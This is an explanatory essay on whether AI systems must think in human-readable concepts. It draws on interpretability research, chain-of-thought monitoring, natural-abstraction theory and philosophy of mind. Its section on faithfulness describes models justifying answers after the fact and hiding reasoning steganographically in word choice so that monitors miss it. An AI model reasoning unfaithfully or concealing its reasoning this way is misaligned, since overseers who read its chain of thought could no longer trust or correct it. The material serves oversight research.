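# Must machine thoughts take the form of concepts people can read?

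## What would it mean to read a machine's thoughts?

An AI system passes through intermediate states between the input and the answer. Researchers in AI safety and philosophers of mind disagree about whether those states have to take the form of concepts that a person could recognise and name. The disagreement matters in practice because AI companies oversee their systems partly by reading the reasoning the systems write down. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count this among the most valuable ways of monitoring advanced AI and warn that it is under threat.

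Most of the systems at issue are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples, mostly text that people wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how such a network learns but not what it learns. Even its makers therefore have to examine the network to find out how it organises its intermediate states.

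### Between the question and the answer

Suppose someone gives a language model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continues with "8". The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Legs" is probably one token, while a rarer word such as "crookedly" is split into several. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer uses the lists to compute new numbers and adds these to them. The numbers computed for one token at one layer are the model's activations at that point.

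These lists are long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger has 61 layers and lists of 7,168 numbers, and the smaller has 43 layers and lists of 4,096. If each of the eleven words in the spider sentence makes one token, one pass through the larger model produces about 4.8 million activations, counting just one list per token at each layer.

In the standard design, a layer does two things. Writing *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> for the lists after layer ℓ, Barez and colleagues give the step as

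*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attn<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub>) + MLP<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*′<sub>ℓ</sub>),

where *h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> is the sum of the first two terms, and where they leave out some rescaling for simplicity. The attention part (Attn) moves information between positions, so that the list for the last word, "is", can pick up something from "legs" and "webs". The other part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and it often seems to be where the network retrieves facts. Since both parts add to the list, later layers can still use what earlier layers put there, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Here "8" comes out on top. The model appends it to the text, and the whole process starts again for the next token.

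A person answering the same question works out that the animal is a spider, an idea that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In a language model, that idea could appear in two places. The model might write it down first: "Spiders spin webs. A spider has eight legs." Text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. It serves as a notepad, because every token already written becomes input for the tokens that follow. Or the model might answer at once, in which case the step, if there is one, has to happen in the activations. It does seem to happen there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found "spider" in a model's middle layers and changed the model's answer from 8 to 6 by replacing "spider" with "ant".

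A model that writes out a chain of thought also does a great deal of computation that never appears in the text, because each token takes its own pass through all the layers. When a network works through several steps of an argument in its activations and writes none of them out, researchers call this latent reasoning.

### Concepts, representations and features

Philosophers mostly agree that concepts are "the building blocks of thoughts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) puts it, but they disagree about what else belongs in the definition. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines them as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. The requirement that they be recombinable comes from the generality constraint, a well-known philosophical principle that someone who has the concepts to think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Limiting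 the definition to deliberate conscious thoughts excludes some things that look like concepts. For instance, English speakers sort the sounds "r" and "l" into separate categories and hear a sharp difference between them, but they can do this without any idea of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking.

Shea's definition raises a difficulty for machines, since it makes a link to consciousness part of what a concept is, and one of the two views below says that this link is the whole explanation. Barez and colleagues require only a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, and it need not have a natural human description. A definition that works for both sides keeps Shea's idea that concepts recombine but leaves out consciousness. On this definition, a concept is a reusable unit of thought that groups cases together and can combine with other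 units. The concept "spider" groups tarantulas with money spiders, and it can combine with "number of legs" or "number of eyes". A concept also need not have its own word. People who are moving house think quite fluently about *things to sell at a garage sale*, an example from Shea.

A concept has to exist somewhere in the machinery, as what researchers call a "representation", but fields use that word very differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts its meanings by how much they require of an internal state. In the loosest sense, the state only has to carry information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense also requires the information to be useful for the system's goals and in a format the rest of the system could use. The retina's signals don't meet the format requirement, because they contain information about which object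 is in view but the brain must process them much further before anything else can use it. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the state. Harding's criteria for language models, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises them, similarly require that the activations carry information about something and that the system use this information to perform its task.

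In the strict sense, which is the one that matters for reading thoughts, a representation is a pattern in the activations that reliably tracks something and that the network uses in its later computation. A pattern that appeared whenever spiders came up but had no effect on anything would be a trace of spiders, and finding it would not explain how the model reached the answer eight.

Researchers first hoped to find such patterns in single neurons, which are single numbers in the list. The trouble is that one neuron often responds strongly to several things that seem to people to have nothing in common. Many now look for directions instead, meaning fixed mixtures of all the numbers in the list. On what Barez and colleagues call the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, the activations for an input *x* are approximately a weighted sum,

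*h*(*x*) ≈ α<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub>φ<sub>3</sub> + …,

in which each φ is a direction, perhaps one for "spider" and another for "question about quantity", and each α measures how strongly that direction is present for this input. A list of 7,168 numbers has room for far more than 7,168 directions if they may overlap a little, which would explain why single neurons look so muddled. The hypothesis has counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

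Components like these are features. Barez and colleagues' formal definition ties a feature to a concept, and they introduce the term for concepts that people can interpret. Elsewhere in the same survey, they also use it for whatever a decomposition method extracts, including components that may turn out to be illusory. The second usage is safer here because it leaves open whether a person can make sense of a given feature.

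### Three senses of "readable"

A thought can be readable in form, meaning it consists of words rather than numbers. It can be readable in content, meaning someone could translate its meaning into concepts that people have or could learn. It can also be readable in size, meaning it is small enough for one person to follow in full. People who argue about machine thoughts often switch between these senses, although a thought can easily be readable in one sense but not another.

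The spider pattern is unreadable in form, because it is a list of thousands of numbers, but its content is an idea that small children understand. A chain of thought in a foreign language is a milder case. Under the scoring guide in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), it can score zero for legibility because it is in a different language from the prompt, yet earn full marks for containing all the reasoning behind the answer. When millions of patterns like the spider one occur at once, each standing for something familiar, there are also too many for a person to read through, and only their content is readable.

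If a model wrote "lamp, lamp, river, so 8", using "lamp" and "river" as private labels for regularities in its training data that no person has ever had reason to notice, a reader would recognize the English words but have no concepts to translate them into. This would be true however short or long the text was. The cases on record look less extreme. Davies and Bearman cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning models used tokens in ways unnatural to human readers. They also note that OpenAI, in a recent report on misbehaving agents, printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' original reasoning, presumably because the original was too hard to follow. That OpenAI could translate the reasoning suggests that people could still understand its content.

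Text a model writes can be too long for a person to follow even when it is in plain English. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about fifty hours without breaks, and they would have forgotten the beginning by the end. A single neuron's activity is easy to follow because it is just one number, but it isn't in words, and if the neuron responds to several unrelated things, its value doesn't translate into any one concept.

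Of the three senses, content is the hardest to pin down, because people don't all have the same concepts. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews a long line of research on whether people from different cultures and language groups represent the world differently, and on whether children's concepts change so much as they grow up that they may not be commensurable with adults' concepts. The test therefore has to admit concepts that a person could learn with some teaching. But it would exclude nothing if every exact description counted, since anybody could describe any activation pattern by writing out its arithmetic. A translation should count only if it gives the person a concept they can recognise in a new case and combine with other things they know. Whether everything in a network would pass this test is unsettled. Barez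 and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that some meaningful internal computations may have no faithful description in natural language.

### Readable and faithful

Text that is readable in all three senses can still misinform. Davies and Bearman treat faithfulness as a separate condition, which requires the written reasoning to reflect the computation that produced the answer. They propose grading legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and they deliberately exclude faithfulness and correctness from the grade, so a muddled argument that leads nowhere can still be perfectly legible.

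Researchers distinguish three ways in which readable text can be unfaithful, and no single test catches all of them. First, the model may justify an answer it has already reached. In the spider question, it may settle on "8" from a crude association between webs and that number, then write "spiders have eight legs" afterward. Researchers test for this by planting a cue that shifts the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Second, the model might need to write something, whatever its content, because writing more tokens gives the network more passes through its layers, while the useful computation happens in the activations. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance drops, as it should if the model relies on what the text says. Third, the model may hide its reasoning in the choice or order of innocent-looking words, which is called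 steganography. If an answer gets worse when someone rewords the chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader could not see.

A model's written reasoning can also be faithful without being readable. The model could write in a dense shorthand that nobody else understands and depend on every character of it. The distinction also applies to a network's activations. If a researcher labels an activation pattern "spider", the label may be easy to read and fit every example, even though the network reaches its answer some other way.

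### Two views

In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, Block (1994) calls a mental state access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. He distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, so an access-conscious state may or may not involve any feeling.

According to the necessity view, human-readable concepts are part of capable thinking itself. In the strong form of the view, any capable mind must organise its thoughts into concepts that people could understand, whatever its history or training, because the structure of the world or the demands of reasoning require it. The weak form is that capable minds strongly tend towards such concepts, with possible exceptions.

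On the by-product view, people think in these concepts because human consciousness, at least in the access sense, evolved together with communication. Human thought therefore comes in units that a person can hold in mind and pass on to someone else. In the strong form of the view, thought in general does not need such units, and any that an AI shares with people must come from its training, for example from human text. In the weak form, a mind that never had to explain itself tends to organise its thinking differently, though it may partly overlap with human concepts.

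Both views are mainly about the content of thoughts. Supporters of the necessity view can accept that a machine's thoughts are lists of numbers, far too many to follow, and supporters of the by-product view can accept that today's models write fluent English. The strong necessity view says that machine thoughts must take the form of concepts people can read, while the weak version says only that they tend to. A single capable system whose thinking could not be translated despite every attempt would refute the strong version, but it could be an exception under the weak version.

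## Why might any capable mind have to think in concepts people can follow?

The necessity view covers minds with no human ancestry and no human text to learn from, so an argument for it must start from something such minds would share with people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor started from what it takes to have thoughts. The AI safety theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell start from statistical patterns in the world. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, builds on their work and adds a claim about how people understand so much despite their small working memories.

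### Thoughts made of reusable parts

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that thinking is computation over sentences in the head. These sentences belong to an inner code, which philosophers call Mentalese, rather than to English or any other spoken language, and the code's symbols combine according to a grammar. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument for such a code in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which criticized the neural networks of the time.

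Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the observation that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity, and it is close to the generality constraint that Shea uses to define concepts. They assumed that systematicity can't be a coincidence. If the thought has separate parts for John, Mary and loving, and each part keeps its meaning when it changes position, then a mind that can form the first thought already has everything it needs for the second. A mind that stored each thought as an unstructured whole could easily have one and lack the other. They concluded that thoughts have recombinable parts.

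A mind with symbols for 100 people and 100 relations can combine those 200 parts into a million thoughts like "John loves Mary". A network with one unit for each whole thought would need a million units and would have to learn the meaning of each separately.

The argument extends from human minds to every capable mind only if capable thinking requires this kind of recombination. Ruthenis's earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, gives a reason to think it does. An AI that plays chess and argues with people could keep a separate model for each task if the two tasks were unrelated. But if its chess opponent is also the person it is arguing with, what happens in one task can help explain the person's behavior in the other, as when a heated argument leads to a bad move. The AI then needs a single concept of this person that it can use in both tasks. A planner can't easily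 know in advance which facts will matter to which problem, so it has to be able to combine any of its concepts with any other.

Some early evidence suggested that language models lacked this ability. The same post cites the ROME experiment, in which researchers edited a model's stored facts so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model answered questions about the tower accordingly, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspected that either researchers had failed to find the model's unified picture of the world, or the systems were not yet capable enough to need one. The experiment is weak evidence about current models, and an edited fact may not spread through a model the way a fact learned in training does.

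Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that neural networks faced a dilemma. Either a network carried out the operations of a symbol system, in which case the symbols did the explaining, or it left systematicity unexplained. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, answered in 1990 with a way to store structured thoughts as numbers. Simply adding a list for John to a list for Mary gives the same total whoever loves whom. Smolensky's method first multiplies each person's list by a list for a role:

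"John loves Mary" = **lover** ⊗ **John** + **loved** ⊗ **Mary**,

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. If the list for "lover" is (1, 0) and the list for "loved" is (0, 1), this amounts to writing John's numbers in the top row of a table and Mary's in the bottom row. Swapping the rows gives the other thought. So a thought can have recombinable parts and still be unreadable in form.

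The more serious limitation for the necessity view is that systematicity constrains how concepts fit together, not which concepts a mind has. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument therefore gives good reason to expect reusable units in a capable mind, but not units that a person would recognise. Imagine a machine that describes the weather with two numbers, *u* and *v*, where *u* is the temperature plus the humidity and *v* is the temperature minus the humidity. A day with a temperature of 20 degrees and a humidity of 60 per cent is *u* = 80, *v* = −40. The machine can combine any value of *u* with any value of *v*, so its thoughts about weather are just as systematic as a person's, but neither number stands for anything people ordinarily think about. These numbers are easy to translate, since half of *u* + *v* is the temperature. If each number mixed thousands of quantities, the machine's thoughts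 could be just as systematic, but translating them might be hopeless.

### Concepts that the world supplies

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, good summaries of the world are features of the world itself, so different minds should arrive at the same concepts. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* applies this to AI systems. In a domain that people already understand, a system should arrive at the concepts they use, and in a new domain, at the concepts they would have reached on their own.

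Wentworth and Lorell have turned part of this idea into mathematics. They study latent variables, which are quantities that a mind infers from what it observes. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. First, it makes the parts independent, so that once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other:

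*P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) · *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).

Second, a mind can recover Λ from either part alone. In practice, both conditions only have to hold approximately.

Suppose a coin is flipped 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. For someone who doesn't know the coin's bias, the two batches are related, because 700 heads in the morning are a reason to expect roughly 700 in the afternoon. But if they already know that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the morning's results don't help them predict the afternoon's. The bias therefore meets the independence condition exactly.

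It also comes close to meeting the recovery condition. The share of heads in a batch of *n* flips estimates the bias *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a fair coin and 1,000 flips, this is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If the bias had to be a multiple of ten per cent, rounding the share of heads from either batch would give the correct bias for a fair coin about 998 times in 1,000. With batches of only ten flips, the standard error would be about 16 points, too large for either batch to identify the bias reliably. A quantity like this is a natural latent only if each part of the world contains enough evidence of it.

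Other summaries of the same flips fail. Either batch is usually enough to tell whether the bias is above one half, but knowing this leaves the batches related, because coins that land heads 60 per cent and 90 per cent of the time get the same description. The bias together with the name of the coin's maker makes the batches independent, but nobody could work out the name from the flips. Knowing the total number of heads in both batches makes them more closely related, because anyone who also knows the morning's count can subtract to get the afternoon's.

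These conditions matter for alien minds because they leave very little freedom in how to summarise the flips. Suppose one mind uses the summary Λ and another uses Λ′, and both are natural. The second mind can work out Λ′ from either the morning flips or the afternoon flips alone, and gets the same answer. But given Λ, the morning and afternoon flips are independent, and two independent results are guaranteed to agree only if there is just one value they can take. So Λ fixes Λ′. By the same reasoning, Λ′ fixes Λ, so the two minds have the same information under different labels.

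The result survives small errors. In terms of entropy *H*, which measures uncertainty, and mutual information *I*, which measures how much one thing tells about another,

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) + *H*(Λ′ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) + *H*(Λ′ | *X*<sub>2</sub>).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known. The right side adds up how far Λ falls short of making the parts independent and how far Λ′ falls short of being recoverable from each part. When all three shortfalls are small, the two concepts are nearly the same.

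This argument is much stronger than systematicity alone, because it specifies which concepts different minds will share. But it assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the flips and divide them into the same parts, and the world outside the coin example can be divided in many ways. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives the case of someone who learns about humanity one group at a time. Going by country, they form concepts of nationalities; by industry, concepts such as "mathematician" and "artist"; and by political movement, different concepts again. Nobody can work out what a mathematician is from a set of concepts about nationalities. Ruthenis doesn't regard this as a problem, because each grouping still reflects real regularities. A commenter on the post replied that an AI could contain several versions of one human concept, weighted differently, and could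 leave out some human ways of dividing the world almost entirely.

What a mind wants also affects which regularities it learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point about *Research Agenda*, the 2025 post in which Ruthenis set out his own argument. Byrnes wrote that someone who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could learn more about them than any human has ever known, perhaps including whether the sheep's diet affects how the wool creases. Such facts are endless, so a mind's interests have to select among them. Ruthenis replied that designers could choose the training data, and that a good model of the world needn't store every idea in advance. People can think of a triangular lightbulb without already having the concept. This reply accounts for new combinations of familiar parts, but it doesn't show that a machine with very different interests would start from those parts.

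Some useful facts aren't natural latents. For example, nobody can tell whether a key fits a lock by examining only one of them. A concept like this fails the recovery condition, so the proof doesn't guarantee that two minds will share it. Ruthenis accepts that a full theory must cover both this kind of information, which exists only in the combination of parts, and information repeated in every part.

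### A world that people can understand in small steps

*Research Agenda* argues from the premise that people can read their own models of the world. They can retrieve concepts such as "cat" and "tree", understand them and reason with them. This is surprising because working memory holds only about four items at once, by a common estimate, yet a person may understand an economy or a large piece of software.

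Ruthenis attributes this to chunking. People break the body down into organs, tissues and cells, learn about each separately, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts. They also reason downwards. To predict how a foreign crisis will affect an acquaintance at a particular company, they can estimate its effect on the economy, then on that company, then on her job, without thinking about any other company. In both directions, the steps are what Ruthenis calls "locally simple", meaning that each is simple for a person who has already taken the earlier ones.

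He then infers from the success of chunking that the universe really has levels of organisation that can be understood separately, since chunking would not work without them. His final premise is that the shortest complete description of the world would state each shared fact only once, at the level where it applies. That description would therefore have the same layered structure that people use, and a powerful enough compression process would find that structure.

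The coin shows how sharing shortens a description. The length needed for two batches together is

*H*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>) = *H*(*X*<sub>1</sub>) + *H*(*X*<sub>2</sub>) − *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *X*<sub>2</sub>).

If every bias is equally likely at the start, describing the batches separately takes about 1,450 bits on average, and describing them together saves just under four. The saving is small because nearly all of the description records chance outcomes that no concept could predict. But that saving is all the information one batch contains about the other.

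The shortest description might still be in a language as hard for people to read as a network's activations. Ruthenis proposes measuring length in a language people can read, such as the programming language Python. The compression process may produce another language, but that language must be defined in Python, and the definition counts towards the total length. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of locally simple steps, like the series of discoveries by which scientists might have reached the same language. He argues that it could not be a trained neural network, because every parameter would count towards the length, and a billion parameters at two bytes each would add two gigabytes.

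This last step is doubtful. A description doesn't have to list a network's parameters if it includes the short program that trains the network. The decompressor can run that program on the data it has already unpacked and use the resulting network to unpack more. So a short description can use an opaque network.

#### Skills people cannot explain

A commenter under the post rejected the first premise, arguing that people who ride bicycles or touch-type can't read off how they do it. If they could, switching to the other hand would be much easier. If people could read their own visual processing, learning to paint would take less practice. Almost everyone can produce grammatical sentences, but most people have to be taught the rules. Another reader gave the example that people don't need to prove anything about volumes to know that a large box won't fit inside a smaller one.

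Ruthenis conceded that people don't have full access to their own minds, but argued that they have a vast body of conscious knowledge, including all of science and technology, and that an AI's model of the world would be extremely useful if people understood it that well. The critic answered that science is a poor guide to individual minds, because a collective effort can only accumulate steps that people can explain to each other, while a single researcher's "taste" for promising ideas is often hard to explain. The critic also guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that making a model readable to this standard would set it back about four generations, so a readable model taken from GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6.

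Ruthenis's reply may be enough for his own project, because he wants to build a readable model and needs only to show that one is possible. The necessity view has to show that any capable mind must think in concepts people can follow. Vision and the control of movement are highly capable forms of processing that work without concepts their owner can report. People might still be able to translate them, just as linguists have written down many rules that speakers follow without knowing it. But although Ruthenis offers the human mind as proof that a mind can read its own model of the world, the human mind also works without reading large parts of its own processing.

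#### Programs nobody can follow

Another commenter questioned the choice of Python. Some languages are easier to read than others, but no language makes every program readable, and a shorter program can be harder to understand than a longer one. For instance, few people would guess that `n & (n-1) == 0` tests whether a positive whole number *n* is a power of two. The test makes sense once you know that a power of two in binary is a 1 followed by zeros. Subtracting one turns it into a 0 followed by ones, so the two numbers never have a 1 in the same place.

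That example suits Ruthenis's argument because the explanation consists of locally simple steps. Other programs have no such explanation. Even simple steps are not enough for understanding if there is nothing to summarise along the way. The code for SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, is public, takes up only a page or two, and consists of elementary operations. Yet nobody knows a concept that would predict the output for a new input, and the only way to find out is to run the program.

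The commenter suggested that Ruthenis might be relying on the universe not to require programs of this kind, and Ruthenis agreed that this is part of his hope. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the world itself has simple levels, and much less on Python than it first appears to.

A third critic cited a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. It shows that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be roughly that complex. More capable predictors of this kind must therefore be more complicated. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily by looking up the article they need. His reply answers the objection, because Legg's theorem limits only how small a predictor can be and doesn't rule out dividing a large one into parts that a person could read.

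#### What simple physics leaves to compress

Ruthenis tried to explain why the universe should have such levels in Part 4 of the series, published on 26 September 2025. He argued that histories with stable higher levels have shorter descriptions, so simplicity favours them. A commenter objected that the laws of physics may be very simple. If so, the laws and the initial state are enough to generate the entire history, and adding a description of cells or markets only makes the account longer.

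Ruthenis first suggested that higher levels could help compress the initial state. He then admitted that this didn't save the argument, because a universe could start out orderly and immediately become chaotic without its description getting any longer. He had offered bounties of $5 to $100 for useful criticism and valued this objection at $20.

His second reply was that nobody can specify the initial state with infinite precision. If a number between 0 and 1 doubles every second and loses any whole part, its binary digits move one place to the left each time. Someone who knows the starting value to twenty binary digits, or about one part in a million, can predict nothing about the number after twenty seconds. In a world like this, describing a longer history requires more digits of the initial state. A high-level fact about the future, such as the existence of a particular kind of system,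 shortens the description if it takes fewer bits to state than it reveals about those digits. Ruthenis later added that, at any fixed level of precision, physical laws behave as if they contained randomness.

The critic replied that this holds only if the unknown digits have no simple pattern, and that a preference for histories of this kind doesn't explain why the fundamental laws are simple. They had also pointed out that some measures of complexity don't count random noise, and that under such a measure simple laws would again leave nothing to compress at higher levels. The exchange did not settle whether the shortest description of the universe contains anything like a cell.

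However, no actual mind needs the shortest description of the universe. Even with perfect knowledge of physics, nobody could predict a shopkeeper's prices by computing the motion of every particle in the shop. A mind with limited memory and time has to use summaries, whether or not they shorten the complete history. The critic also mentioned that a measure of complexity with a limit on memory might favour several levels. These limits support the necessity view better than compression alone does, but they also make the right size for a summary depend on how much a particular mind can hold at once.

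### From shared concepts to readable ones

Even if minds share concepts, it doesn't follow that people can read them, though people often go straight from one claim to the other. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI safety researcher, says one reason for optimism is that more powerful systems will probably be easier to understand, because they will use features that humans also tend to use. A comment under *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that even if a fairly strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, people can count on understanding an AI's concept only if a natural version of it exists, the AI learns that version faithfully, and people can understand it. The commenter thought this reasonably likely for "trees" or "dogs".

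The proof about natural latents shows that two minds which meet its conditions have the same information, but not that people could understand that information. It would hold just as well for two machines studying something no person could grasp. Evidence that separately trained networks converge on similar representations wouldn't show that people could understand those representations either. To reach that conclusion, Ruthenis asks readers to suppose that the most natural language for describing the world is one people could understand in theory, given years or decades of work. That assumption may well be true, but it is much of what the necessity view has to prove.

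The limits of human working memory are a reason to doubt that any capable mind must think in concepts people can follow. People can hold only about four items in mind at once, so they need steps that involve about that many. A language model can draw on thousands of words of context at once, and it represents each position in each layer with a list of thousands of numbers. If it learned a regularity that depended on three hundred interacting quantities and could not be split into smaller regularities, nothing obvious would stop it from using that regularity as a single unit. A second model might learn exactly the same unit. A person could name the unit and perhaps learn when it applies, but could not follow how it works.

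Sharing a model of the world with a machine also wouldn't guarantee that people could read its reasoning. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* expects an AI's concepts to be easier to decode than its plans and thoughts, whose format might differ between humans and machines, or even between AI systems. An overseer might then recognise every object in a machine's model of the world without being able to tell what the machine was working out about them.

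## Could conceptual structure be a by-product of consciousness and communication?

Ruthenis's main evidence that a mind can be readable is the human mind. On the by-product view, this evidence is misleading. People can follow their own thoughts because their ancestors had to explain themselves to one another, and a machine may have no such history. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have supplied parts of the case for this view, though most of them were not writing about machine thoughts.

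### Thoughts that people had to share

In *On 'the genius of the species'*, a section added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, Friedrich Nietzsche argued that people became conscious of their thoughts because they needed to tell others about them. People can think, feel, want and remember without noticing it, and he believed that most mental life goes on this way. He thought a solitary predator would not have needed to be conscious of its thoughts, but early humans were in constant danger and relied on one another for help. To get it, a person had to know what was wrong and express it in signs that others would understand.

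If Nietzsche was right, people are conscious only of what they could put into signs. He called conscious thought "the shallowest, worst part" of thinking, because people lose whatever is peculiar to them when they translate their thoughts into terms everyone shares. He thought people's awareness of reason came from communication, but not reason itself. He admitted that his answer was a conjecture, and possibly an extravagant one.

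Nietzsche's claim that the need to report made some human thinking conscious would be empty if "conscious" simply meant "reportable". The claim is substantive if "conscious" means Block's access consciousness, which also covers thoughts that guide reasoning and action. An animal with no way of reporting anything might have such thoughts.

Shea, the neuroscientist Chris Frith and colleagues made a more precise proposal in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014): conscious metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, is for coordinating people who are working on a shared task. Brains track their own reliability all the time, and this doesn't have to be conscious. Someone reaching for a cup in dim light relies more on touch and less on sight, without having to think "I can't see very well". But people can also consciously think "I'm fairly sure" and say so.

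Frith had helped to run an experiment that shows how useful this can be. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of people to detect a faint target in brief displays. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than either did alone. When one of them saw much less well, the pair did worse than its better member. These results fit a model in which the two people exchange only how confident they are:

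*s*<sub>pair</sub> = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>) / √2,

where *s* is how sensitive each observer is to the target. A person's confidence, in this model, is the strength of their impression divided by the noise in it. Adding two confidences adds the signals, while the noise grows only by a factor of √2. Two equally good observers therefore gain about 41 per cent. But if one is only a fifth as sensitive as the other, the pair reaches 1.2/√2, or about 85 per cent of what the better observer would manage alone. If they could exchange their raw impressions and say how noisy each one was, they would reach √(1² + 0.2²), or about 102 per cent. A level of confidence is easy to pass on, but it leaves out something that would have helped.

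Animals that can't talk also keep track of what they know. Robert Hampton (2001) let rhesus monkeys decline a memory test, and they declined more often when he had shown them nothing to remember. Shea and Frith could reply that the monkeys used only unconscious metacognition. That may be right, but it makes their proposal hard to test in any animal that can't report its confidence.

### Speech turned inward

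In *Thought and Language* (1934), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that shared speech becomes private thought. Young children often talk to themselves aloud while they play, and in his view this talk goes silent and becomes the inner speech of adults. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had regarded it as immature speech that dies out as children learn to take account of their listeners.

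Vygotsky reasoned that if children's talk to themselves grows out of conversation, it should depend on the child's sense that somebody understands. So he put children among deaf children, or among children who spoke a foreign language, and they almost stopped talking to themselves. In other experiments, he made a task harder, for instance by leaving out a pencil the child needed for a drawing. The children then talked to themselves nearly twice as much, often working out what to do. He concluded that children learn to direct themselves with words they first used with other people.

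Vygotsky held that thought and speech have separate roots and merge in early childhood. Others have gone further and treated thinking itself as something people learn. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the conscious mind to a virtual machine, a program that makes one kind of computer behave like another, and argued that people acquire much of it from culture. Long multiplication is a good example of learned thinking. Most people can't see at a glance that 47 × 86 is 4,042. They follow steps that a teacher explained, so they can explain those steps to someone else. If all deliberate thinking were like this, creatures without language would have none of it, so this bold version of the idea is the easiest to test.

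Even if people think in ways they can't explain, their culture may keep only the thoughts they can explain. The critic of Ruthenis's first premise made this point about science. A mathematician who finds a theorem through a hunch still has to publish a proof, and later mathematicians inherit the proof. The published record therefore makes thinking look more orderly than it was. The critic added that collaborating AI systems might face the same pressure to explain their thoughts, but that this would guarantee only that the systems could understand each other.

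In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They criticised the assumption that neural networks learn human concepts simply by getting good at a task. They noted that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate about the world, and that machine-learning training had not included this requirement.

Their remark is less decisive for a language model than for a network that sorts photographs, because people wrote most of the model's training text to communicate. Freiesleben and König also gave a reason for the difference between people and networks that has nothing to do with communication. People face many different tasks, while a network with one simple task can get by with shortcuts. This suggests that an AI with enough different tasks would need abstract concepts even if it never explained anything to anyone,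 much as Ruthenis argued about the AI that both plays chess and argues with its opponent.

### The argument in full

Put together, these ideas make the following argument:

1. Most human thinking goes on without consciousness. (This is about people as they are now.)
2. People evolved to be conscious of some of their thoughts because they needed to communicate them. (This is about human evolution.)
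3. A thought can pass between minds through a narrow channel only if it comes in units that both minds recognise. (This is about all minds that communicate.)
4. Conscious human thoughts therefore come in such units, and children learn the units of their community and use them to think in private. (This is about human evolution and upbringing.)
5. Nothing else, either in the world or in the demands of reasoning, forces a mind to use units that people would recognise. (This is about all minds.)
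6. So a mind that never had to explain itself need not have such units, and if an AI has them, they come from its training. (This is about all minds.)

Speech conveys information slowly. Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured 17 languages and found that they all convey about 39 bits per second. The larger DeepSeek model computes 7,168 numbers for one token at one layer. If each number took 16 bits, passing them all on at the rate of speech would take about 49 minutes. People therefore have to select and summarise to communicate, while networks that can copy activations to one another don't.

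The conclusion about machines depends almost entirely on the claim that nothing else forces a mind to use such units, which no fact about human evolution can establish. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately. Similarly, communication could have given humans their concepts while some other pressure gave similar concepts to another kind of mind.

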